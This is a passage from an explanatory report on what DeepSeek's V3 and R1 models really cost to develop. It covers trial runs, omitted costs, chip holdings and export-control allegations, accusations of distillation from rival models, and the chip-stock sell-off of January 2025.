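Both methods helped most with programming and slightly lowered the score for general knowledge. The programming gains are less impressive than the scores suggest, because the HumanEval programming test has only 164 problems and the rise from 44.5 to 53.7 percent means 15 more correct solutions. Two-token prediction barely changed how well the larger model predicted ordinary text.

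A further trial suggests that the models improved because the load was balanced over a whole batch of passages, rather than because of the bias itself. The usual penalty applies to each passage separately, which leaves experts less free to specialise. When DeepSeek applied a penalty to whole batches instead, models with one billion and three billion parameters did just as well as with the bias.

DeepSeek tested 8-bit training against 16-bit training on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The prediction error differed by less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considered within the normal variation between runs. But training of the smaller model broke down when the team used the coarser 128-by-128 blocks for some of the values in the backward pass.

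The V3 report has no such trial for the choice that saved the most computing, which was to use a mixture of experts instead of a dense network. For latent attention, it relies on V2's trials, in which the method outperformed the alternatives. Epoch AI wasn't sure how far to trust those results.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) collected outside evidence on mixtures of experts in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They measured gains by how many times more computing a baseline needs to match a more efficient model. The Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture of experts, trained about seven times as fast as a dense model that used the same computing per token. DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter mixture matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the computing, a gain of 2.5 times. The researchers estimated a gain of about 11 times for V3 over Llama 3.1 405B, but warned that the models differ in other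 ways. The lower figures, together with Qwen's results, suggest that the mixture of experts produced a large part of V3's advantage over Llama, and that better data and other improvements produced the rest.

Sanderson and colleagues also argue that mixtures of experts help most in very large models, trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. In smaller models, the overhead of routing can outweigh the benefit. V3's training used about 33 times that threshold, so a laboratory with far less computing could not expect the same proportional saving.

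### What was new, and who else used it?

Most of the ideas were older than V3. Mixtures of experts go back to 1991, and researchers had used them in large language networks by 2017. DeepSeek had already used fine-grained and shared experts in V2. Interconnects traced multi-token prediction to a Meta paper from earlier in 2024, though V3 makes its two predictions in sequence rather than independently, as Meta's version does. Other teams had trained smaller models with 8-bit precision. DualPipe extends earlier scheduling methods.

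The newest parts were DualPipe and the bias method, which a team including several V3 contributors had published that August. DeepSeek also said it was the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. Getting everything to work together was also an achievement. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well.

Some American laboratories may have trained models more efficiently than DeepSeek did. Epoch AI's best guess in early 2025 was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by about six months in efficiency. Those companies published little about their methods, so V3 was compared with Llama, and it looked more exceptional than it might have next to their models.

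Other developers soon adopted similar methods. Interconnects, whose author worked on the open OLMo models at the research institute Ai2, wrote that the OLMo team was taking direct inspiration from DeepSeek's techniques. Meta gave up the dense design for its next generation of models. Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models* lists Llama 4 Maverick as a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Meta may not have been copying DeepSeek, because mixtures of experts were already well known.

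### Why R1's extra training was cheap

The reinforcement learning and other training that turned V3's base model into R1 added only about 5% to the cost of the final training run, mainly because the base model could already solve some of the problems. R1-Zero's training compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of 16, so if all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about solving that problem.

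V3's base model began with 15.6% accuracy on the AIME. If every problem were equally hard, 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time (1 − 0.844¹⁶). For a model that succeeded on 1% of attempts, the figure would be 15%, and most of the computing would be wasted. Real problems vary in difficulty, so V3's figure was lower than 93%, but a stronger starting model still wastes fewer attempts. Epoch AI made the same point and concluded that most of the difficulty in making R1 was having a good, fast and cheap base model.

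Reinforcement learning also used little text compared with pretraining. Even if R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers averaged a generous 10,000 tokens each, they would total 53 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the amount in V3's pretraining. Each token took more chip time because the model had to generate it before learning from it, but R1-Zero still used less than 4% as many GPU hours as pretraining.

DeepSeek's training method reduced the cost further. Many reinforcement-learning systems train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. DeepSeek instead used the average score of a group of answers to the same question. Checking answers with programs also took very little computing. V3's design made generating answers more efficient, because it used only 37 billion parameters for each token and its small cache let a chip work on many answers at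 once.

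## What did the figures leave out?

DeepSeek's two totals covered only chip rental for the final training runs. They left out earlier research, smaller and failed runs, most of the work on data, and all salaries. These items probably brought V3's development cost to tens of millions of dollars. By one outside estimate, DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had also spent more than $500 million on chips, but those chips served many projects.

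### Trial runs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes some of the research that the figures left out. DeepSeek tested two-token prediction, bias balancing and 8-bit arithmetic on smaller models, and the report gives those models' sizes and the amount of text they trained on. With those details, the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives a rough estimate of the computing the tests used.

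| Trial | Models trained | FLOP | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token prediction | 4 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.3% |
| Bias balancing | 4 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 5.6% |
| 8-bit against 16-bit arithmetic | 4 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8.0% |
| Coarser scaling of 8-bit numbers | 1 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| Total | 13 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 19% |

The last two rows assume that their models used as many parameters per token as the same-sized models in the other trials. DeepSeek may also have used one model in several comparisons, which would lower the total. At V3's training speed, all 13 runs would take about 506,000 GPU hours and cost about $1 million at $2 an hour.

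Training broke down in the trial of the coarser scaling, which used a small model and about 300 billion tokens. That run cost roughly $7,000, while training the full-size V3 on the same amount of text would have cost $108,000. Laboratories try ideas on small models first because of this difference in cost, and the practice helps explain how V3's final run could go so smoothly.

These are only the trials that DeepSeek chose to publish. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that the experiments behind V3's pretraining used two to four times as much computing as the final run. That would be 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU hours, or $11 million to $22 million. Lambert based the estimate on the common practice of making thousands of runs with small models, probably of one to seven billion parameters, to limit the time spent on large models that turn out not to work. Lambert's colleagues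 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before they were happy with the method for Tülu 3, a family of open models, and a cost table like DeepSeek's would include only one of those runs.

The $294,000 reported for R1 also leaves out an earlier trial. Guo and colleagues first tried their reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and scaled up when the results looked promising. Their cost table counts only H800 hours, and they did not report how long the trial took.

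Some of the omitted costs are too small to matter. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. This is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Even three passes through the 800,000 examples for all six models would take about 8,000 GPU hours at V3's training speed, costing less than $20,000.

### Data and salaries

V3's cost table lists 5,000 GPU hours for post-training, which is less than three hours on the whole cluster. That stage used 1.5 million examples, which took a good deal of work to make. For mathematics, programming and logic, DeepSeek trained separate expert models with fine-tuning and hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, using answers from an internal version of R1. These models wrote candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the good ones. For creative writing and simple questions, an earlier DeepSeek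 model wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

The 5,000 GPU hours probably cover only the training of V3. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took almost 10 GPU hours per step. At that rate, 300 steps would take about 2,900 GPU hours, so training two expert models for 300 steps each would take more than 5,000. Shorter answers would reduce the GPU hours per step, but DeepSeek would also have had to train the internal R1 model.

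Pretraining data needed preparation too. According to Guo and colleagues, the text for V3's base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books. To keep test questions out, DeepSeek searched for matching passages and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. A count of GPU hours doesn't include the processors and engineers that do this kind of work.

Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought that the staff could easily cost more than $10 million a year. That estimate is low, at only $72,000 per author. The report also credits about 30 people with data annotation. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and repeated a claim that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. If everyone had earned that much, the payroll would have been about $195 million a year, which is surely too high. But even Lambert's $10 million is nearly twice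 the cost of V3's final run.

Some of this labour went into methods that DeepSeek used in several models. Patel and colleagues wrote that latent attention, the memory-saving method that first appeared in V2, took a team several months. There is no single correct way to divide that cost among V2, V3 and R1.

### Owning and running a cluster

The $2 rent does include part of the cost of owning chips, because a company that rents them out has to recover what it paid. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, DeepSeek's account of its A100 cluster, that renting for about two years can cost as much as buying. At $2 an hour, two years of constant use costs about $35,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's server costs, discussed below, works out to about $32,000 per chip.

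An owner pays for idle chips as well as busy ones. If a laboratory's chips do useful work only half the time, each useful hour costs twice as much as it would if they were always busy. A price based on the hours of one successful run leaves out the cost of idle time, repairs and the spare capacity that lets researchers start an experiment when they want to.

Running a cluster cheaply also takes engineers. High-Flyer built its 10,000-chip cluster in 2021 with a cheaper version of the A100 and put one network card in each eight-chip server, where Nvidia's standard server had nine. The cluster needed 122 network switches, compared with 1,320 for one built from Nvidia's standard servers. An and colleagues calculated that the whole system cost about half as much as Nvidia's design, while each chip ran at 83% of the speed. But the team had to write its own software for communication between chips,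 storage and job scheduling. Many of the same engineers later worked on V3, and their earlier work helped lower the cost of its final run, which didn't include their salaries from those years.

### The $1.6 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's actual spending came from SemiAnalysis on 31 January 2025. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating costs at $944 million. Heise, a German technology news site, published SemiAnalysis's breakdown by chip type, which also includes the older A100s.

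| Chip | Estimated number | Status under American export rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Banned in October 2022, after High-Flyer had bought its chips |
| H100 | 10,000 | Banned in October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal in January 2025 |

SemiAnalysis based the estimate on its own research into the chip market, since DeepSeek has never published its accounts or a list of its chips. Patel and colleagues were more certain about a lower figure, and said they were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. They also described the H20s as orders, so DeepSeek may not have received or paid for all of them.

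The $1.6 billion is the price of equipment that lasts for years, while the $5.6 million is the cost of using some of it for two months. Many readers mistakenly treat the larger figure as a correction of the smaller one. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading, research, training and answering users' questions. V3's run needed only 2,048 of them, and those could be used again afterward.

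Spreading the larger figure over the chips' working life makes the comparison fair. Suppose the servers last four years and the $944 million covers running them for that long. The total is about $2.54 billion for 50,000 chips, which can supply 1.75 billion GPU hours. Each hour costs about $1.45, so V3's 2.788 million hours cost about $4 million. An H800 hour should cost more than this average, because most of the other chips are H20s, which do much less arithmetic. Even so, SemiAnalysis's estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's, because V3's final run used about 0.16% of the GPU hours the equipment could supply in four years.

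A few weeks earlier, Lambert had estimated that DeepSeek's computing cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the whole company cost closer to $500 million a year than to $5.5 million. He warned that his margin of error was large because he knew little about the cost of doing business in China and did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips. For comparison, SemiAnalysis's figure of $2.54 billion comes to about $640 million a year over four years, excluding salaries.

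Lambert relied on other people's estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H800, so that equals roughly 6,300 to 15,800 H800s. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $110 million to $280 million a year, which fits Lambert's figure for computing. But V3's final run and Lambert's estimate of its experiments add up to at most 14 million GPU hours, about a quarter of what 6,300 H800s could supply in a year. Either the remaining capacity was used for other models, users or trading, or sat idle, or V3 needed far more experiments than Lambert thought. A yearly budget of $500 million is therefore a poor guide to what V3 cost.

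### Which chips did DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until 2023. The suspicion that it also had H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell there, spread in January 2025, when Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of them. Heise suggested that Wang may have confused the H100 with the Hopper generation as a whole. Patel and colleagues also distinguished H100s from other Hopper chips, but their count still included 10,000 H100s.

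Reuters reported more evidence that June, in a story that NDTV ran as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. A senior State Department official said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export rules, but would not say whether those attempts had succeeded. Three other people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

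These statements can all be true. The officials were talking about chips DeepSeek could access, while Nvidia was talking about chips DeepSeek had used. A company might train its published models on legal chips and use banned ones for experiments or serving customers. In most cases, Chinese companies can also legally rent advanced chips in other countries, which would count as access but not smuggling.

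There is less doubt about the A100s. High-Flyer bought them before the ban, and An and colleagues described the 10,000-chip cluster in detail in August 2024. In a September 2025 story carried by CTV News, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s for the first time in the supplement to its *Nature* paper. The new information in the supplement was that DeepSeek had used A100s to prepare for R1.

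In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department about records that Nvidia had given the committee. The letter quotes an internal document from Nvidia, which made the chips, as saying that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". This is probably not independent support for DeepSeek's figure, because the quotation matches a sentence in the abstract of the V3 report word for word, and Nvidia's staff had probably copied it.

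The letter is better evidence of another input that DeepSeek's figures left out. It described extensive help from Nvidia's engineers, who were not on DeepSeek's payroll, in making training more efficient. According to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, the records cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, when DeepSeek was developing V3. The chairman was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reason to stress the help, but he also called it standard support for a commercial partner.

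Later allegations concern models that came after V3. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an American official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its next model at a data centre in Inner Mongolia on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The official would not explain how the US government knew. Illegal supply is common enough to make such claims believable. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing. None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V3 on anything other than H800s.

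### OpenAI's final runs were a small share too

DeepSeek's figure looked suspicious partly because few companies publish the cost of a final run, so there was little to compare it with. In 2025 Epoch AI tried to break down OpenAI's computing costs, using press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. It estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $2 billion on computing for research and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development.

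It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It chose this period to allow for the delay between training and release. These runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, preparatory runs, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

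Most of the $500 million was for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges (each the square root of the low figure times the high one) gives a cost of about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars, much as one can for V3.

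The inputs are uncertain. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. The $2 billion for research is also partly a guess. The reports gave $1 billion as one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. If it was three, the final runs' share would fall to about 8%. But the main finding is hard to overturn. Even if GPT-4.5's cluster size, training time and hourly price were all at the top of their ranges, its final run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

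Final training runs also took a minority of computing spending at companies closer to DeepSeek's size. Denain and Wu estimated that they accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on computing for research and development over a year, and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and would be about 12% without it. Denain and Wu also noted that researchers keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

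If the final run made up the same share of V3's development computing as final runs did at these three companies, that computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. Adding the final run to Lambert's estimate gives $17 million to $28 million. Neither range includes salaries.

A cheaper final training run does not mean that a model was cheaper to develop. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably took more computing once experiments were included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

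### Did DeepSeek mislead the market?

The documents give little support to the accusation that DeepSeek concealed its resources. It published its assumed GPU rental price and a list of the costs it had excluded a month before chip stocks fell. Four months before that, it had written publicly about its 10,000 A100s. According to Patel and colleagues, it even advertised access to tens of thousands of GPUs in its job postings, which a company trying to hide its resources would be unlikely to do.

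DeepSeek presented the number flatteringly. The abstract of the V3 report gives the GPU hours for "full training", and only the introduction mentions that earlier research was excluded. DeepSeek also never published its total costs, even after the smaller figure became famous. Lambert thought that a Chinese company under export controls had an obvious reason to advertise how much it could do with little, and admitted that he would probably do the same.

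Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left R1's computing out of the January paper because the figure would have revealed more chips than were consistent with DeepSeek's account. In September, DeepSeek reported that it had used 512 chips for R1, a quarter of the number it had used for V3. If that is accurate, Patel and colleagues were wrong, at least about the training itself.

The claim that DeepSeek built a frontier model for $6 million is true only of the final training run. A laboratory that already had DeepSeek's design, data and software could have repeated that run for about the same amount. In January 2025 no other laboratory had all three, and Lambert expected others to need a few years before they could train a model as good as V3 for $5.5 million.

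Calling V3 a frontier model is also generous. It performed about as well as GPT-4o, but Patel and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4o was already seven months old when V3 came out. By then, OpenAI had announced o1 and o3, which were much better at reasoning.

When only final training runs are compared, DeepSeek's saving looks large but not miraculous. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At V3's cost per operation, that much compute would cost $16 million to $81 million, or about 3 to 15 times as much as V3's pretraining. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other model that V3 roughly matched, in the tens of millions of dollars.

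## Did DeepSeek rely on models that others had paid for?

DeepSeek probably relied on OpenAI's models to some extent, because V3's pretraining text included web pages with answers those models had written. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek also collected such answers deliberately, while DeepSeek says R1 did not learn its reasoning that way. Even if OpenAI is right, this would explain little about why the reported $5.6 million was so low, because nearly all of that sum was for pretraining, the stage where using a rival's outputs saves the least.

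### How distillation passes on capability

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, describes distillation as a common way to produce training data. A developer sends the teacher thousands of questions and fine-tunes the student on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

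Distillation is cheap because the teacher model's worked solutions give the student model a target for every token. In reinforcement learning, the student has to find a correct solution by trial and error, and an attempt thousands of tokens long may earn only a single score. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write new problems, which reduces spending on human annotators.

OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on research and training, but customers pay only a small price per token for its models' answers. If DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 partly on such answers, OpenAI bore part of the cost of developing DeepSeek's models. In that case, a laboratory with the same budget but no such answers to train on might have ended up with a weaker model.

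### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's answer

Shortly after R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The brief argues that this contradicted DeepSeek's low reported training costs, but DeepSeek's count of GPU hours could be accurate even if some of the training text came from a rival's model.

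DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. According to *Scientific American*, DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The updated preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* describes where the main training material came from.

| Material | Amount | Source, according to DeepSeek |
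|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens | Web pages and e-books |
| First readable examples | Thousands | R1-Zero's answers, edited by V3 and human annotators |
| Reasoning examples | About 600,000 | Correct answers from a partly trained R1 |
| Other examples | About 200,000 | Mostly V3's fine-tuning data and methods |
| Pairs of answers for training a helpfulness scorer | 66,000 | V3's judgements of which answer was better |

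DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's base model may have picked up knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models. Its pretraining text ran to July 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally added any such text in the last phase of pretraining. Other laboratories that train on recent web pages take in the same kind of material, so it is a poor explanation for why V3 needed so much less computing than Llama 3.1 405B.

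DeepSeek's denial to the referees covered only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It did not cover other companies' models or the conversation and writing data that R1 reused from V3. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check the table above.

Two outside researchers nevertheless found the answer credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But Tunstall said other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that the method worked well enough without them.

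### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI repeated its charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, this time to train R1's successor (Taipei Times, 2026). The memo described "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). According to FDD's summary, these included reaching OpenAI's models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers.

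Anthropic reported eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

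According to Anthropic, the DeepSeek accounts asked Claude for several kinds of help. They had it grade answers against a set of criteria to produce scores for reinforcement learning. They gave it finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, which produces step-by-step training examples. They also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid subjects censored in China.

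DeepSeek's training of R1 gives a sense of how much 150,000 exchanges with Claude could do. To build the model that scored R1's answers for helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair of answers four times, which comes to at least 264,000 judgements for the 66,000 pairs it kept. The exchanges would cover a little over half of that. But small datasets can be valuable, and R1's first round of fine-tuning used only a few thousand examples.

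Anthropic concluded that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It published no measurements of how much these capabilities had improved the Chinese models, and it had reasons to stress the problem, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. Its evidence that someone at DeepSeek used Claude to produce training data is much stronger than its evidence about how much the data helped.

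The American government then made similar accusations. A White House memo of 23 April described industrial-scale distillation by entities based mainly in China but, as Defense One noted, named no companies. An advisory from several agencies on 8 September named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). Neither the advisory nor separate figures from Anthropic measured how much distillation had contributed to China's AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

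China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. That is true of distillation in general, but it does not address the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service.

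These accusations are weak evidence about V3 and R1, which came out more than a year earlier. OpenAI's memo was mainly about later models, and Anthropic did not say when the DeepSeek exchanges took place. The accusations do make it more plausible that DeepSeek would use a rival's outputs when it had the chance.

### Could R1 have learned to reason without a teacher?

If R1 copied its reasoning from an American model, that model was almost certainly from OpenAI's o1 family. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o therefore could not have supplied many correct solutions to problems that hard. DeepSeek said it used OpenAI's published scores for o1 because the model was difficult to access from mainland China, but resellers could have provided access.

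R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek didn't need o1's answers. Its training included no fine-tuning on written examples and used only programs to check answers, so a teacher model could not have helped at any stage. Yet it came within two points of R1 on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and beat R1 by 75.8% to 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. R1's later training stages, which did use written examples, mattered far more for following instructions, raising that score from 46.6% to 83.3%. Any rival outputs in those examples would therefore have improved R1's ability to follow instructions more than its mathematics.

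DeepSeek published R1-Zero's parameters, so anyone can test the model, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word that it was trained without fine-tuning. R1-Zero's answers mix languages and are hard to read, which supports the claim, because these flaws would be odd in a model trained on polished answers from o1.

DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning only brought out solutions by OpenAI's models that the base model had already seen on the web. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024. OpenAI announced o1 a month later, so the model could not have learned from o1's answers, though it might have seen answers from older chatbots. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

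### What a teacher saves

DeepSeek's own experiments show how useful a strong teacher model can be. DeepSeek improved Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in two separate experiments, one using reinforcement learning alone and the other using fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
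| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did better on every test than the one trained with reinforcement learning, and it probably cost far less to train. Three passes through the distillation examples would take about 2,000 GPU hours at V3's training speed, or $4,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek didn't report the cost of the reinforcement learning, but that run used as many answers per step as R1-Zero's and a similar number of steps. Even if it needed only a tenth of R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU hours because the model was smaller, it would have cost about five times as much as distillation.

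The $4,000 covers only the last step, because Alibaba had already pretrained the base model and DeepSeek had already trained R1. The distilled model also scored lower than R1 on all four tests.

This result makes the allegations against DeepSeek plausible, since a company with access to a strong rival's reasoning would have good reason to use it. It also shows that a model can improve a great deal without a teacher, since reinforcement learning alone took a model smaller than V3 to 47% on the AIME, about five times GPT-4o's score.

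### Why pretraining still costs money

Distillation saves much less in pretraining because pretraining uses so much text. The computing for V3's pretraining cost DeepSeek about 36 cents per million tokens. If DeepSeek had bought all 14.8 trillion tokens from a rival at $10 per million, the text alone would have cost $148 million, about 28 times as much as the computing. DeepSeek would still have had to train on it.

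The volumes alleged in 2026 are small compared with V3's pretraining text. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion tokens, or 0.5% of that text. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would come to 0.005%.

A rival's outputs could have reduced the cost of post-training by a larger proportion, but that cost was small to begin with. Suppose R1's extra training would have cost ten times as much without them, or $2.94 million instead of $294,000. The final-run cost of R1, including its base model, would have risen from $5.86 million to about $8.5 million. That is a substantial increase, but the run would still have been cheap by the standards of the American laboratories.

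DeepSeek's early trials confirm how much R1's cheap post-training depended on a strong base model. The company first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. It saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

Distillation could have saved more on development. A good teacher model can replace some human annotators, supply scores that would otherwise require a separate model, and spare researchers many failed attempts at making training data. A laboratory without a teacher might therefore have to spend more than DeepSeek did to develop V3. Distillation might still have barely changed the $5.6 million figure, which left out most development costs. Toner told the senators that distillation lets Chinese developers in general speed up or skip some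 stages, but is unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason they keep up.

### Copying outputs and copying ideas

A laboratory that needs a leader's outputs cannot replace the leader's spending, because it can improve only while someone else keeps building better models. Anthropic reported that when it released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had stopped training new models, MiniMax would have had nothing newer to copy from it.

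Distillation can sometimes produce a student model that outperforms its teacher, especially if the developer discards wrong answers or adds reinforcement learning afterwards. But DeepSeek concluded that going well beyond existing capabilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need a lot of computing power.

A laboratory that needs only published ideas is in a stronger position because it can continue if a rival closes its accounts. It pays for its own pretraining but saves money on experiments that others have already run. The first section's hypothetical laboratory spent $18 million on trials and $2 million on its final run, and good published research would mainly reduce the $18 million. If the leaders stopped publishing or experimenting, the laboratory would have to pay for more of those trials itself.

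V3 and R1 fit this second description better. DeepSeek paid for V3's pretraining, designed much of its architecture, and developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1. The evidence does not rule out some help from rivals' outputs, most likely in conversation and writing, but DeepSeek could probably still have trained both models at close to the reported cost under a ban on distillation.

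## Why did chip stocks fall on 27 January 2025, and was the inference sound?

Investors sold because they thought cheaper models would reduce demand for chips. They might have been right, but this did not follow from DeepSeek's figures, because cheaper AI also attracts more use, and in January 2025 nobody had good evidence of how much more. By late 2026 the largest buyers of chips were spending far more than before the sell-off, though this doesn't prove that they needed to.

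### What fell, and for how long

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, cutting the company's market value by $593 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Nvidia had also set the previous record, a loss less than half as large, in September 2024.

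| | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| Broadcom (chips) | −17.4% |
| Marvell (chips) | −19.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.2% |
| Vistra (electricity) | −28.3% |
| Constellation (electricity) | −20.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.7% |

Some of the worst losses were outside the chip industry, among power producers. Investors had bid up their shares in the hope that they would supply data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. Constellation, for example, planned to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to power data centres for Microsoft, according to an Associated Press story in the Milwaukee Independent. Good (2025) reported for S&P Global that two other producers, Talen and NRG, fell 21.6% and 13.2%.

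Most other stocks rose that day, including 351 in the S&P 500. Shares of the big technology companies that buy Nvidia's chips were mixed. Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, while Amazon barely moved and Meta rose 1.9%. This makes some sense, because a company that buys chips can benefit from needing fewer of them.

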